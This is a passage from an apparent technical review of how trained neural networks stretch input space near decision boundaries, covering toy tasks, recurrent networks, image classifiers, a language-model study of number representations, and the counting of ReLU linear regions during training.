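In these tasks, the hidden layer stretched the space near the borders where each input variable switches on or off, while the output was most sensitive near the borders where the answer changes. The difference can't be seen in the XOR task, because switching either angle always changes the answer, so the two sets of borders coincide. In the AND task, switching $\theta_1$ changes the answer only if $\theta_2$ is on, and vice versa, so the answer borders are only half as long in total as the input borders.

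The same movement in the hidden layer can change the output probability by very different amounts. Suppose the hidden layer turns the angles into two variables, $v_1$ and $v_2$, which are 1 for "on" and 0 for "off", and the logit for the AND task is $10(v_1 + v_2 - 1.5)$. Switching $v_1$ from 0 to 1 moves the hidden representation by the same distance whether $v_2$ is 0 or 1. If $v_2 = 1$, the switch raises the logit from −5 to 5 and the probability from 0.007 to 0.993. If $v_2 = 0$, it raises the logit from −15 to −5, and the probability stays below 0.01.

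A hidden layer can therefore have a ridge where the predicted class doesn't change. This fits the hypothesis that training magnifies the space near decision boundaries, because there are also ridges along those boundaries. But a ridge in a hidden layer doesn't imply a decision boundary, because it may mark a border that matters only to an intermediate step.

How a network separates the problem into steps also depends on its number of layers. For XOR, a network with two hidden layers formed the simple pattern of ridges at its first layer. A network with one hidden layer had to handle the angles and the logical rule together, and its sensitivity rose and fell repeatedly across the borders. The two networks performed about equally well.

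### Feature learning and lazy training on the same task

Brandon and colleagues also compared the feature-learning and lazy regimes by training networks with 100 hidden units on XOR and changing only the variance of the initial weights. Large initial weights lead to lazy training, while small ones lead to feature learning because they must grow and reorganise before the network can produce the right outputs.

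Like the networks with only four hidden units, the feature-learning networks developed localised sensitivity near the borders. In the lazy networks, the hidden layer stretched the whole torus strongly and in a random pattern. Yet the outputs of both the feature-learning and the lazy networks were most sensitive near the borders, which is consistent with the theory of lazy training.

The two kinds of network differed most on inputs outside the training data. When Brandon and colleagues left a square region of the torus out of training, the feature-learning networks classified points there correctly and the lazy ones did not. A feature-learning network's weights discard the cosines, so it treats an angle of 120 degrees exactly like one of 60 degrees, which has the same sine. Training on one lets it classify the other. The lazy network mixes sines and cosines at random, so it can't generalize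 this way. The advantage therefore comes from discarding an irrelevant direction, and the experiment gives no separate evidence that the ridges themselves help with new inputs.

Tests with noisy inputs support this reading. When Brandon and colleagues added noise to the angles, the two kinds of network lost accuracy equally. When the researchers embedded the torus in a space with more dimensions and added noise in all directions, the feature-learning networks were more accurate, and their advantage grew with the number of dimensions. Most of that noise points away from the torus, in directions that training has made these networks insensitive to.

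The same contrast appears in a two-dimensional problem. Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Similarity Metrics for Neural Representations on Riemannian and Statistical Manifolds*, used cross-entropy to train networks with one hidden layer of tanh units to sort points of a square into classes. They too used the variance of the initial weights to set whether a network was in the lazy or feature-learning regime. The feature-learning networks warped the space near class boundaries, while the stretching in the lazy networks stayed close to its random starting pattern. This difference was visible only in the pullback metric. The two kinds of network looked nearly identical under a standard comparison of their activations, which rotates one set of points to match the other as closely as possible.

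### Training with noisy angles

In another experiment, Brandon and colleagues added random noise to the angles during training but kept the original labels. Near a border, the noise moves some angles to the wrong side, so the classes overlap and the best possible output is a probability between 0 and 1. For noise with a small standard deviation $\sigma$, this probability rises across the border with a slope of about $1/(\sigma\sqrt{2\pi})$, which is 4.0 per radian for $\sigma = 0.1$ and 0.8 for $\sigma = 0.5$.

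The trained networks closely followed the calculated probabilities. With more noise, the stretching at the borders decreased and varied less from place to place. This agrees with Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal's theory, in which more overlap between the classes makes the ideal ridge lower and broader. The height of a ridge therefore depends on how reliable the training data are, even if the boundary stays in the same place.

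### A network that changes over time

The networks so far process each input once. *RNNs perform task computations by dynamically warping neural representations* (Pellegrino and Chadwick, 2025) extends the measurements to recurrent networks, whose units feed back into one another while the input arrives. The paper begins with a non-recurrent network of three hidden units, trained to tell the two halves of a circle apart. The trained network stretched the circle around the two class borders, with each of several activation functions. The untrained network did not.

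Their recurrent network had 100 units and received two noisy signals, $u_1$ and $u_2$, together with a cue that indicated which of them mattered. At the end of each trial, it had to report whether the relevant signal was positive or negative. If $h$ is the state of the units, $W$ the recurrent weights and $b_i$ the weights through which signal $i$ enters, the sensitivity $a_i = \partial h / \partial u_i$ starts at zero and changes according to

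$$\frac{d a_i}{dt} = \left( W\, \mathrm{diag}(\phi'(h)) - I \right) a_i + b_i.$$

As in a layered network, only the slopes $\phi'(h)$ depend on the current state, so they account for any difference in sensitivity between signals of different strengths.

Early in a trial, the network was about equally sensitive to both signals. By the end, it had strongly compressed differences in the irrelevant signal and stretched the space along the relevant signal near zero, where the correct answer changes. Pellegrino and Chadwick also trained a recurrent network to remember two angles and reproduce them later. This task has no decision boundary, and the network did not stretch the space around any particular angle.

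Pellegrino and Chadwick tested whether the warping matters for performance by adding a penalty when training the decision network. The penalty controlled the ratio of squared stretching along the relevant signal to squared stretching along the irrelevant signal.

| Training of the recurrent network | Squared error on the test (mean ± standard deviation) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.968 ± 0.708 |
| Task only | 0.001 ± 0.002 |
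| Task, with a penalty for ratios other than 1 | 0.239 ± 0.257 |
| Task, but with the recurrent weights left untrained | 0.234 ± 0.259 |
| Recurrent weights trained only towards a ratio of 50, then the other weights trained on the task | 0.001 ± 0.001 |

Pellegrino and Chadwick conclude that warping is both necessary and sufficient for this computation. But the penalty depends on the balance between the two signals, not on where the network stretches the relevant one. A network could reach a ratio of 50 while stretching every value of the relevant signal equally. So the experiment is good evidence that compressing the irrelevant signal helps, but it doesn't test whether stretching most at the decision boundary helps. Training towards a ratio of 50 also gives the network information about the task, because the penalty depends on which signal is relevant in each context.

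### Why the two studies disagree about width

Storm and colleagues saw the ridge around the circle fade as their networks got wider. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues still saw a clear peak near the wavy boundary in a network with 250 hidden units, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Wavy boundary | Circular boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Points in the data set | 400 | 40,000 |
| Hidden layers when width varies | 1 | Several depths |
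| Units | Sigmoid | Tanh |
| Loss | Cross-entropy | Squared error |
| Measure | Volume element | Maximal stretching |
| Effect of more units | Peak follows the boundary more closely | Ridge fades |

The two results may conflict less than they appear to, because Zavatone-Veth and colleagues describe where the volume element is largest, while Storm and colleagues describe how prominent the ridge is. A ridge could become lower as the network gets wider and still be easy to locate at 250 units. Comparing the height of the peak with the level inside the classes at each width would test this.

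The choice of measure could also matter, and neither group reports both quantities for the same networks. But a second experiment by Zavatone-Veth and colleagues makes it unlikely that the measure is the whole explanation. They trained networks with one hidden layer on the XOR task, using only the four points $(\pm 1, \pm 1)$. As they increased the width from 10 to 500 units, the volume element became more symmetric around the origin, even though the wider networks learned the correct answers faster. So the volume element can also lose its relation to the task in wide networks, as maximal stretching did for the circle.

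Depth is also a poor explanation. Both groups found that contrast grows with the number of layers, so the shallow network with the wavy boundary should have had the weaker ridge. The difference in loss would also predict the opposite result. In the idealised case that Panahi and colleagues solved, squared error produces a ridge at the logit and cross-entropy does not, but in the experiments the ridges faded in the networks with squared error. However, the calculation doesn't apply directly to a hidden layer, and nobody has changed the loss while keeping the rest of either experiment fixed.

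The training regime is the best-supported explanation, although the evidence is indirect. If Storm and colleagues' networks became lazy as they got wider, their hidden layers would have kept a pattern unrelated to the circle. The 250-unit network with the wavy boundary may still have been learning features. According to *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), the regime of a very wide network depends on how the initial weight scale, learning rate and width relate to one another.

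Brandon and colleagues, and Cayco-Gajic and Pellegrino, tested the effect of the regime. At a fixed width, changing the variance of the initial weights was enough to create or remove the ridges at the hidden layer, but they didn't use the wavy or the circular boundary. Storm and colleagues varied the initial variance on their own task, but only between about 0.82 and 1.22 times the standard value. They report how this affected the distribution of exponents in a network with 50 units per layer, but not whether it brought back the ridges in wide networks.

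The difficulty of the task probably contributes too. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues used the same measure, loss and type of unit for XOR and for the wavy boundary, and trained a network with one hidden layer of 250 units on each. That network's volume element was nearly symmetric for XOR but followed the wavy boundary. The learning rate, weight decay and length of training also differed between the two tasks. A readout can easily separate four points using random hidden units, and in the test with random weights it also learned the circle fairly well. A boundary with several sharp bends may require the hidden units to change. Training only the output weights of a 250-unit network on the wavy boundary would test this. If that failed where full training succeeds, the hidden layer would have to change even at this width.

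## Measurements in image classifiers

A small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, so researchers cannot map the stretching over the whole input space as they can with two inputs. Instead, they measure it along paths between images or at individual images in a data set. Both approaches have found more stretching between classes than within them, at least in small and medium-sized networks.

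### Blending real images

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues take two real images $x_1$ and $x_2$ and blend them pixel by pixel:

$$y(t) = (1 - t)\,x_1 + t\,x_2, \qquad 0 \leq t \leq 1.$$

They compute the logarithm of the volume element and record the predicted class at a series of points along this line. The line crosses a decision boundary wherever the predicted class changes. For three images, the blends $t_1 x_1 + t_2 x_2 + t_3 x_3$ with non-negative weights that add up to 1 fill a triangle whose edges are the lines between pairs of images.

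This method examines only blends on the line or triangle, but the volume element at each blend also includes stretching in directions that lead out of the line or triangle.

Blending could produce a peak in the volume element midway along the line even without a decision boundary, because the halfway image has a smaller norm. If two images have equal norms and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.4, the norm of their halfway blend is 84 per cent of theirs. In a wide random network with S-shaped activations, the volume element grows as the norm of the input shrinks. We therefore need to compare these results with the same lines before training and with blends of images from a single class.

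### Handwritten digits

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer of 2,000 units on the MNIST data set of handwritten digits. The layer has more units than each image has pixels, so the ordinary volume element can be used. The network was more than 95 per cent accurate on both training and test images.

Before training, the volume element varied without clear structure along a line from a 7 to a 6, so fainter pixels alone did not create a peak. During training, a peak formed near the middle, roughly where the prediction changed, while values near the two real digits stayed comparatively low. The same pattern appeared along lines from a 1 to a 5 and from a 1 to a 6. In a triangle between a 7, a 6 and a 1, the volume element was large near the centre, where several boundaries meet.

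### Photographs in a ResNet-34

The larger experiment used CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dog, frog and car. The network was a ResNet-34, whose layers form four successive blocks. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues replaced its ReLU units with GELU units, a smooth version of ReLU, so that the derivatives exist everywhere. The network correctly classified about 92 per cent of the test images and more than 99 per cent of the training images.

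The network maps 3,072 input numbers to only 512 units in the last hidden layer, so the volume element is the product of the 512 non-zero singular values. It was again largest near the decision boundaries and smallest inside regions where the network predicts a single class. The boundaries in the triangles were much more convoluted than for digits, and Zavatone-Veth and colleagues describe the pattern as less clear. They also mapped the entropy of the output probabilities, which is high where the network is undecided. High entropy marked the boundaries well but matched a large volume element less closely.

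Two triangles, each between images of a single class, test whether blending itself causes the peaks. In a triangle between three frog images, the network predicted "frog" everywhere and the volume element varied only slightly. In a triangle between three plane images, the network misclassified part of the region as "ship", and the volume element rose near that false boundary. The stretching therefore seems to follow the network's predictions, whether or not they are correct. This is good evidence that blending alone does not cause the peaks, but it comes from only two triangles. Images of the same class may also resemble each other more, in which case their blends lose less contrast.

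A network with standard ReLU units gave similar pictures, with a larger volume element in the linear regions near decision boundaries.

The volume element peaked near the boundary at the output of all four blocks. The contrast between the highest and lowest values on a line was smallest at the first block and largest at the last. To fit the computation into memory, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues reduced each block's output to 512 numbers by averaging over neighbouring positions in the image. Each number is an average over 128 positions after the first block, 64 after the second, 32 after the third and 16 after the fourth. This difference could explain some of the growth in contrast, because averaging over more positions hides local changes. Contrast also grew with depth in their small network with three hidden layers, where they did no such averaging, so depth probably accounts for part of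 the growth.

### How large the peaks are

The plots show the base-10 logarithm of the volume element, so a rise of ten units means a ten-billion-fold increase. If that increase is spread evenly over 512 directions, each direction is stretched only 4.6 per cent more.

The word "magnify" can also mislead, because the peaks near the boundary are relative. In the ResNet-34 of Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, training shifted the singular values at real images downwards, which reduced the volume element there. At least part of the contrast therefore comes from compression around real images. Because a hidden layer's overall scale is arbitrary, we can't tell from absolute values how much comes from expansion near the boundary.

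It's also unclear how much of the extra volume matters to the classification. The differences between ten logits depend on at most nine directions in the last hidden layer, so a peak could come mostly from the other 503, which don't affect those differences, as in the counterexample by Panahi and colleagues.

### Training without labels

Networks can also learn useful features without class labels. The Barlow Twins method gives a network two altered versions of each photograph, for example with different crops and colours. It trains the network to produce matching outputs for both and to make different output units carry different information. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 this way on CIFAR-10 for 1,000 passes through the data.

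Such a network has no decision boundaries of its own, so the researchers trained a separate linear classifier on its 512 features. The classifier reached 84 per cent accuracy on the training images and 70 per cent on the test images. The volume element of the features was again largest near the classifier's boundaries.

The labels can't have caused these peaks, because the network learned its features without them. The peaks may arise because photographs of the same class form clusters and the network stretches the sparsely populated space between clusters. If so, the arrangement of the images, rather than the labels, may also cause part of the pattern in supervised networks. Triangles between images of one class would help test this for Barlow Twins, but Zavatone-Veth and colleagues report that control only for the supervised network.

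For SimCLR, by contrast, the paper's main text reports no clear pattern of expansion, and plots in the appendix even show the volume element dipping at the decision boundaries. SimCLR also trains the network without labels to match two versions of the same photograph, but it pushes versions of different photographs apart.

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues suspect that the measurement is unsuitable for SimCLR. SimCLR places its embeddings (the output vectors it compares) on a sphere of radius one, so only their directions matter. Straight-line distance between embeddings may therefore be the wrong basis for the metric. They suggest using distance on the sphere instead, but leave this to future work, so their explanation is untested.

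The correction could be large enough to matter. Dividing an embedding by its length $\ell$ removes stretching along the embedding itself and divides stretching in every other direction by $\ell$. With 512 features, there are 511 other directions, so if embeddings were 10 per cent shorter at the boundary than at the real images, the division alone would raise the volume element at the boundary by a factor of more than $10^{23}$ relative to the images. If they were longer there, the division would deepen the dip. Until someone makes this measurement, SimCLR is a counterexample to the idea that every good image representation has a larger volume element between classes, but not to the original hypothesis, which concerns supervised training.

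### Sensitivity at individual digits

Storm and colleagues measured the finite-time Lyapunov exponent (FTLE) at the MNIST images themselves rather than at blends of images. Their network had 16 hidden layers of 20 units each and reached 98.88 per cent accuracy. With 16 layers, an increase of 0.1 in the FTLE multiplies maximal stretching by about five.

To display the results, they added a layer of two units just before the output and retrained only this layer and the output layer. They then plotted each image using the inputs to the two units as coordinates, and the images formed ten clusters, one per digit. The FTLE was very small or negative at the centres of the clusters and clearly larger in the areas around them. They computed the FTLE in the original high-dimensional input space, but distances in the plot are not distances in that space.

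Test images with a higher FTLE were misclassified more often. They also had higher predictive uncertainty, which Storm and colleagues calculated as the entropy of the average output of ten networks with different starting weights. One would expect both correlations if sensitivity is highest near the decision boundaries, because images there are easier to misclassify and networks with slightly different boundaries are more likely to disagree about them.

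Storm and colleagues conclude that the ridges locate the decision boundaries, but they did not measure how far each image was from a boundary, so the correlations support this only indirectly. An unusual or badly written digit could cause both high sensitivity and errors for reasons unrelated to its distance from a boundary. If 98.88 per cent is the accuracy on the 10,000 test images, the error curve is based on only about 112 mistakes.

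As a more direct check, Storm and colleagues followed one path across a boundary. They started with an image of a 9 and moved it towards the class 4 through successive small adversarial changes. The FTLE was low at first, rose as the path approached the boundary and fell again on the other side. The intermediate images are artificial, but unlike a pixel blend, the path follows changes that the network is sensitive to, so it is less representative of the boundary as a whole.

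The digit network that Storm and colleagues used was very narrow, with 20 units per layer for 784 inputs. They report no results for a wider digit network, although their ridges around the circular boundary disappeared in wide networks. The one-layer network of Zavatone-Veth and colleagues had a hundred times as many units per layer and still showed a larger volume element at the boundary, but the two studies used different measures, so their results can't be compared directly.

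### Smooth paths between classes

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, in *Categorical Perception*, wanted every intermediate image between two digits to look like a plausible digit. Blending pixels only superimposes the two images, so they instead trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short code and then reconstructs it. Moving gradually from the code of a 4 to the code of a 9 and decoding each step produces a digit whose shape changes smoothly from one to the other.

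They then measured how far the hidden activity moved between neighbouring images on the path. If $\Phi$ and $\Phi'$ are the activities at two neighbouring images, the cosine distance between them is

$$D = 1 - \frac{\Phi \cdot \Phi'}{\lVert \Phi \rVert\, \lVert \Phi' \rVert}.$$

For a small angle $\theta$ between the activities, the distance $D$ is about $\theta^2/2$. Doubling the angle therefore quadruples the distance, which makes a peak in $D$ look taller than the corresponding peak in stretching. The distance also doesn't reflect changes in the overall strength of the activity.

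On a path from a 4 to a 9, the cosine distance was fairly flat before training and had a clear peak at the decision boundary afterwards. To see whether this was typical, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal paired 100 test images of each digit with images of every other digit, which gave 4,500 paths. They discarded paths that strayed into a third class or whose boundary lay too close to one end. They then aligned the curves for the remaining 1,650 paths at the point where the two class probabilities cross, and averaged them. The averaged curves peaked at that point in all three hidden layers, and the peak grew with depth.

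This average rests on much broader evidence than a handful of lines and triangles, but it covers only 37 per cent of the original pairs. The selection favours clean transitions between two classes and excludes places where several classes compete.

In the same study, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal trained a network with six convolutional layers to distinguish photographs of cats and dogs, which it did with about 95 per cent accuracy. They used a separate image generator, trained on a different database, to make two circular paths of 28 images each, one with close-ups and the other with whole bodies. Each path goes from a dog to a cat, to another cat, to another dog and back to the first dog. Two legs of each path cross the class boundary, and the other two serve as controls.

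In the last hidden layer, only neighbouring images on opposite sides of the class boundary were far apart. In the last convolutional layers, the distance between neighbours also peaked at the boundary, but images within a class still differed. The early layers had no peak at the boundary, and their distances mostly reflected how much the pixels changed from one image to the next. These distances were largest where a tongue appeared in the dog's open mouth. Because the steps between images are not equally large in pixel space, a jump in hidden activity can come from a jump in the input. The peaks in the deeper layers are convincing evidence of stretching at the boundary because they did not occur where the tongue appeared.

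### Checking the substitute for Fisher information

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used the cosine distance because it's much easier to compute than the neural Fisher information in their theory. They compared the two directly in *Category learning in deep neural networks*. They trained a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 256 ReLU units and added noise to each unit of the last hidden layer. Because the noise was independent across units, the layer's Fisher information was the sum of the units' contributions, so they could calculate it exactly.

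Averaged over ten training runs, the Fisher information along a path of 31 images from a 4 to a 9 was highest near the decision boundary. Many individual units also changed their activity most steeply between the classes. The same pattern appeared on a path from a 1 to a 7 and in a network with four hidden layers.

After Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal shifted and rescaled the cosine distance curve for the best fit, it almost coincided with the Fisher information curve. The test therefore supports the location and shape of the peak but not its absolute height.

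Cosine distance and Fisher information may not agree in other networks. In this experiment, the variance of the noise was proportional to a unit's activity, so a unit with activity 0.1 contributes about ten times as much Fisher information as a unit with activity 1 and the same slope. Cosine distance weights all units equally and divides by the total activity, so it can also rise because the activity gets weaker. If the noise is correlated between units, Fisher information is no longer a simple sum over units, and Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal note that this makes any substitute for it difficult to check. They did not compare the two measures for the convolutional network that classified cats and dogs.

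### Unrealistic images and narrow slices

The blended images used by Zavatone-Veth and colleagues are double exposures, which a classifier would rarely meet in use. The network was not trained on them, so its behaviour there may be a poor guide to how it treats ordinary inputs near a boundary. A line of blends also crosses the boundary at only a few points, which may not be typical. An image far from the boundary along the line may be very close to it in another direction, as adversarial examples show. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues call the restriction to low-dimensional slices perhaps the most important limitation of their work.

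As a first step beyond slices, they used Dirty-MNIST, a data set that includes ambiguous digits made by an image generator. They trained a network on clean digits only, then compared the volume element at clean and ambiguous images of the digits 0, 7 and 9. The volume element was larger on average at the ambiguous images, with a p-value below $10^{-4}$ for each digit.

The result is useful because these images look like single digits and do not lie on a chosen line. But the p-value does not show that the difference is large. With 1,000 images in each group, a difference of less than a fifth of a standard deviation would reach it. The generated digits may also differ from handwritten ones in ways unrelated to ambiguity, such as blur, so unambiguous digits from the same generator would be a better comparison. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues say that a more rigorous investigation is needed.

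The smooth paths of Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal answer the objection more fully. Their images are plausible, the digit paths are numerous, and the cat and dog paths include same-class controls. But they measure movement along only one direction, so they can't show whether volumes also grow. The ambiguous digits test volumes but include no path across a boundary. Both kinds of evidence indicate that sensitivity is higher between classes, but the claim about volumes depends more on the artificial blends.

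### Larger models

The evidence for peaks at decision boundaries comes from networks that are small by current standards. Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used a different test on VGG16, a network with 16 weight layers trained on the thousand classes of ImageNet. They compared distances between images of the same class with distances between images of different classes, and found that the two became easier to tell apart in deeper layers, as in their digit networks. This does not show that the stretching result holds for ImageNet, because whole classes can move apart without a local peak at the boundary.

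Work from 2026 has made related measurements on larger vision models, but has not shown whether these models stretch input space near decision boundaries. Szymkowiak and colleagues measured how trained, untrained and adversarially trained ImageNet encoders respond to changes of different sizes around individual images. These measurements describe each image's surroundings, but locating a ridge would also require knowing where the decision boundary is. Bond and colleagues applied a pullback metric to vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Their metric measures distances in the model's feature space by their effect on a task, so it does not describe how the model stretches pixel space.

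The closest result for language models comes from Cacioli (2026), *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, which examined how six models with 3.8 to 9.2 billion parameters represent numbers. Cacioli placed each number in four ordinary sentences, averaged its hidden activity across them and compared the distances between numbers with two descriptions. One assumed that distance depends only on the difference between the numbers' logarithms. The other added a fixed amount for pairs on opposite sides of 10 or 100, where numbers gain a digit.

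The description with the extra distance fitted better in every model and at every layer of the main analysis. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, it improved the rank correlation with the measured distances by 0.32 at 100, compared with 0.02 at 150, where the number of digits does not change. The improvement in this model was also only 0.02 at 10, so the evidence there is weaker. Temperatures showed no comparable effect at the border between "cold" and "hot".

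Cacioli attributes the extra distance to the written form of the numbers. Going from 9 to 10 adds a character, and in four of the five model families it also adds a token, a unit of text that the model processes, so the input changes more from 9 to 10 than from 8 to 9. The study did not divide the movement of the hidden activity by the size of this input change, and three of the model families could not reliably output the correct category even though their representations separated the categories. The result is evidence of extra distance where the format changes, but it doesn't establish that training stretched the space around a decision boundary.

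No one appears to have measured input-space stretching at the decision boundaries of vision transformers or language models. The memory needed for the volume element explains only part of this gap, because maximal stretching and the slope of a logit difference take much less computation. In a language model, one could follow a path between the input vectors for two words and check whether the stretching peaks where the predicted next token changes.

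## Observations over the course of training: linear regions and late robustness

Most of the measurements so far compare a network before and after training. In a ReLU network, researchers can also follow the pattern during training by counting the borders between linear regions. In 2024, a group that did this reported that the borders move away from the training data late in training and gather near the decision boundary. At about the same time, the networks became harder to fool with adversarial examples. Later studies confirmed parts of this, but it's still unclear whether the movement of the borders causes the added robustness.

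### Linear regions and their borders

A ReLU unit passes its input on if it is positive and outputs zero otherwise. Each unit switches on or off along a surface in input space, which is flat for units in the first layer and can bend for units in later layers. These surfaces divide the input space into linear regions. The same units stay on throughout a region, so the stretching can change only at the borders between regions.

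Two units are enough to build a classifier with one input:

$$f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{relu}(x + \tfrac13) - 3\,\mathrm{relu}(x - \tfrac13) - 1.$$

To the left of $-\tfrac13$ both units are off and $f = -1$. Between the two kinks only the first unit is on, and $f = 3x$. To the right of $\tfrac13$ the two slopes cancel and $f = 1$. The decision boundary is at $x = 0$, in the middle of the steep ramp. If the kinks were at −1 and 1 and the flat parts stayed at the same height, the slope would be 1 instead of 3. Moving the kinks towards the decision boundary therefore makes the ramp steeper.

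Borders and stretching are still different things. The ramp's slope is 3 at $x = 0$, although no border passes through that point. The function $3x$ has slope 3 everywhere and no borders. Adding $0.01\,\mathrm{relu}(x - 2)$ to the ramp creates a new border but changes the slope by only 0.01. Borders and stretching appear together in the ramp because its output is flat inside both classes and has to rise between them. They don't at the hidden layer, where the stretching of the two activations $\mathrm{relu}(x + \tfrac13)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(x - \tfrac13)$ is 0 on the left, 1 in the middle and 1.41 on the right, so it is highest inside a class.

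### How to count borders near an input

Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, estimate how many borders pass close to an input $x$. They call this number the local complexity and compute it as follows:

1. Pick 25 random directions at right angles to one another and place two points on each, at a distance $r$ on either side of $x$. The usual $r$ is 0.005.
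2. Feed these 50 points into the first layer and count the units that are on for some of the points and off for others. The border of each such unit passes between the points.
3. Feed the layer's outputs into the next layer, count again, and continue to the last layer.
4. Add up the counts and average the total over many inputs, typically 1,024 training images, as many test images and as many random points.

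The procedure uses no labels. It took about 28 seconds for 1,000 ImageNet images in a ResNet-18, so it is practical for networks where computing the volume element is not. The count is exact for the chosen neighbourhood in the first layer but approximate in later layers, because each layer deforms the neighbourhood that the points span. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, the deformation stayed small for $r$ up to 0.014. On a small MNIST network, the estimate rose and fell with an exact count of the regions.

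What the count means depends on the radius. In the ramp, $r = 0.05$ gives a count of 1 at a kink and 0 at both the decision boundary and $x = 1$, so a low count can mean either a steep region or a flat one. With $r = 0.4$, the count is 2 at the boundary and still 0 at $x = 1$.

### Three phases of training

Humayun and colleagues describe three phases in which local complexity around the data first falls, then rises until the network fits its training set, and finally falls again. The first fall depends on the starting weights and does not occur if they are very large. During the rise, local complexity can be higher around training images than around test images, which suggests that the network places extra borders around the examples it is memorising.

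In a four-layer network with 200 units per layer, trained on 1,000 MNIST images, the second fall in local complexity began after roughly 10,000 of 100,000 training steps. Local complexity also fell around random points, so the borders between linear regions had not simply spread into empty parts of the input space. The researchers located the borders by computing the exact regions on a two-dimensional slice through three training images. The regions around the images were large, and the borders were concentrated along the decision boundary.

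They also compared squares of equal size in another MNIST network, whose initial weights were eight times the usual size. Two squares near the decision boundary contained 88,362 and 123,156 regions, while two squares further away contained 32,018 and 33,273. The slope of the network's output was also largest in the regions along the boundary, so in these slices the network stretched input space most where the regions were also more densely packed.

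The evidence that the borders between linear regions move away from the data is broader than the evidence for where they go. Averages over about a thousand images in many networks show the borders moving away. The evidence for where they go comes from pictures of a few slices of input space, most of them from MNIST networks.

Özkan and Hirsch (2026) provide a check on different data in *Affine Geometry of Gaussian ReLU Networks via Conditional Kac-Rice Formulas*, where they derive a formula for the expected number of borders in a wide random network. The density of borders at an input depends only on the input's distance from the origin, as the volume element does in the infinitely wide networks that Zavatone-Veth and colleagues analysed. The formula accurately predicted the number of switching units along lines between held-out cases from the Wisconsin breast cancer data. Training then reduced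 this number between cases of the same class and increased it between cases of different classes. Training therefore moved borders rather than just removing them, although the total along a line doesn't show how close they lie to the decision boundary.

Nobody has explained why the second fall comes so late. Humayun and colleagues expect borders to concentrate at the decision boundary, where the learned function curves most, but say this does not explain the delay. They also found that the migration happened earlier when they increased the width of an MNIST network from 20 to 2,000 units. Storm and colleagues, by contrast, saw their ridges around a circle fade in wide networks. The two studies used different activation functions and measured different quantities, so comparing them directly would require taking both measurements on the same networks.

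### Robustness that arrives late

Grokking is when a network starts to do well on test data long after it has fitted its training data. Humayun and colleagues looked for a similar delay in accuracy on adversarial examples. They attacked the test images throughout training with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly moves each pixel a small step in the direction that increases the loss, while keeping the total change to any pixel within a fixed radius.

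The attacks used radii from 0.03 to 0.20, a step size of 0.0156, and 10 steps (100 for MNIST). Ten steps move a pixel by at most 0.156, so the 10-step attack could not reach the limits of the two largest radii, 0.16 and 0.20, unless it started from a random point within them.

In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on adversarial examples began to rise after about 10,000 steps. After 200,000 steps it was almost equal to ordinary test accuracy, which had settled long before. The researchers saw a late rise in several other settings:

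- fully connected networks trained on MNIST
- convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100
- a ResNet-18 trained on Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes that are easy to tell apart
- a 12-layer GPT-style language model trained to predict the next character of Shakespeare, where the attack changed the vectors that represent the input characters.

Larger batches, deeper networks and more training images made the rise happen earlier, while randomly assigned labels delayed the migration of borders. Humayun and colleagues found that weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, could make the migration happen earlier or later, depending on how strong the decay was.

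### Batch normalisation

Networks with batch normalisation did not show the late rise in accuracy on adversarial examples, or showed it only much later. Batch normalisation rescales each unit's input using its mean and standard deviation over the current batch of examples. When Humayun and colleagues added it to their CIFAR-10 convolutional network, local complexity was higher, its first fall disappeared, and adversarial accuracy no longer rose late in training. In a ResNet-18 trained on the full ImageNet data with batch normalisation, local complexity kept growing.

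Their explanation is geometric. If a unit has weights $w$ and switches where $w \cdot v = \mu$, its border is at a distance of $|w \cdot v - \mu| / \lVert w \rVert$ from the activations $v$ that enter the layer. The average squared distance over a batch is smallest if $\mu$ is the mean of $w \cdot v$, and batch normalisation subtracts exactly this mean. It therefore keeps pulling each border into the middle of the data. (The layer then adds a learned shift, so training can still push the border away again.)

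This limits how far the finding applies, because most successful image classifiers use batch normalisation. Transformers mostly use layer normalisation, which rescales the activations within each example and so does not centre a unit's border on the data.

### A theory of local complexity

Patel and Montúfar (2025), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, looked for a mathematical link between the borders and robustness. They replace the count with a smooth density by adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to every unit's threshold, and ask how much border lies near $x$ on average. If $u_i(x)$ is the input to unit $i$ and $\rho_i$ is the probability density of its noisy threshold, the answer is approximately

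$$c(x) \approx \sum_i \mathbb{E}\big[\lVert \nabla u_i(x) \rVert\; \rho_i(u_i(x))\big],$$

where the sum includes only units that can affect the output at $x$. A unit contributes a lot if it is close to switching and if its input changes quickly with $x$. The gradients $\nabla u_i$ are the rows of the layer's Jacobian before the ReLU is applied, so this density combines stretching with closeness to a border.

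For the ramp, both gradients equal 1 and the formula gives these values:

| Input | Slope of the ramp | Density, $\sigma = 0.1$ | Density, $\sigma = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 0$ (decision boundary) | 3 | 0.03 | 1.43 |
| $x = \tfrac13$ (kink) | changes from 3 to 0 | 3.99 | 1.44 |
| $x = 1$ (inside a class) | 0 | below 0.001 | 0.11 |

With little noise, the density peaks at the two kinks and is close to zero at the decision boundary between them. With more noise, it forms one broad peak over the whole ramp.

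The average of $c(x)$ over the data is Patel and Montúfar's version of local complexity, $\mathrm{LC}$. They prove that it limits the total variation $\mathrm{TV}$, which is the average steepness of the network's output at the data. Apart from correction terms that are usually small,

$$\mathrm{TV} \leq \frac{C}{L\,k}\, \mathrm{LC},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $k$ depends on the noise, and $C$ is the largest factor by which the layers after any given layer can amplify a change. If few borders lie near the data and $C$ is not too large, the output must be nearly flat there.

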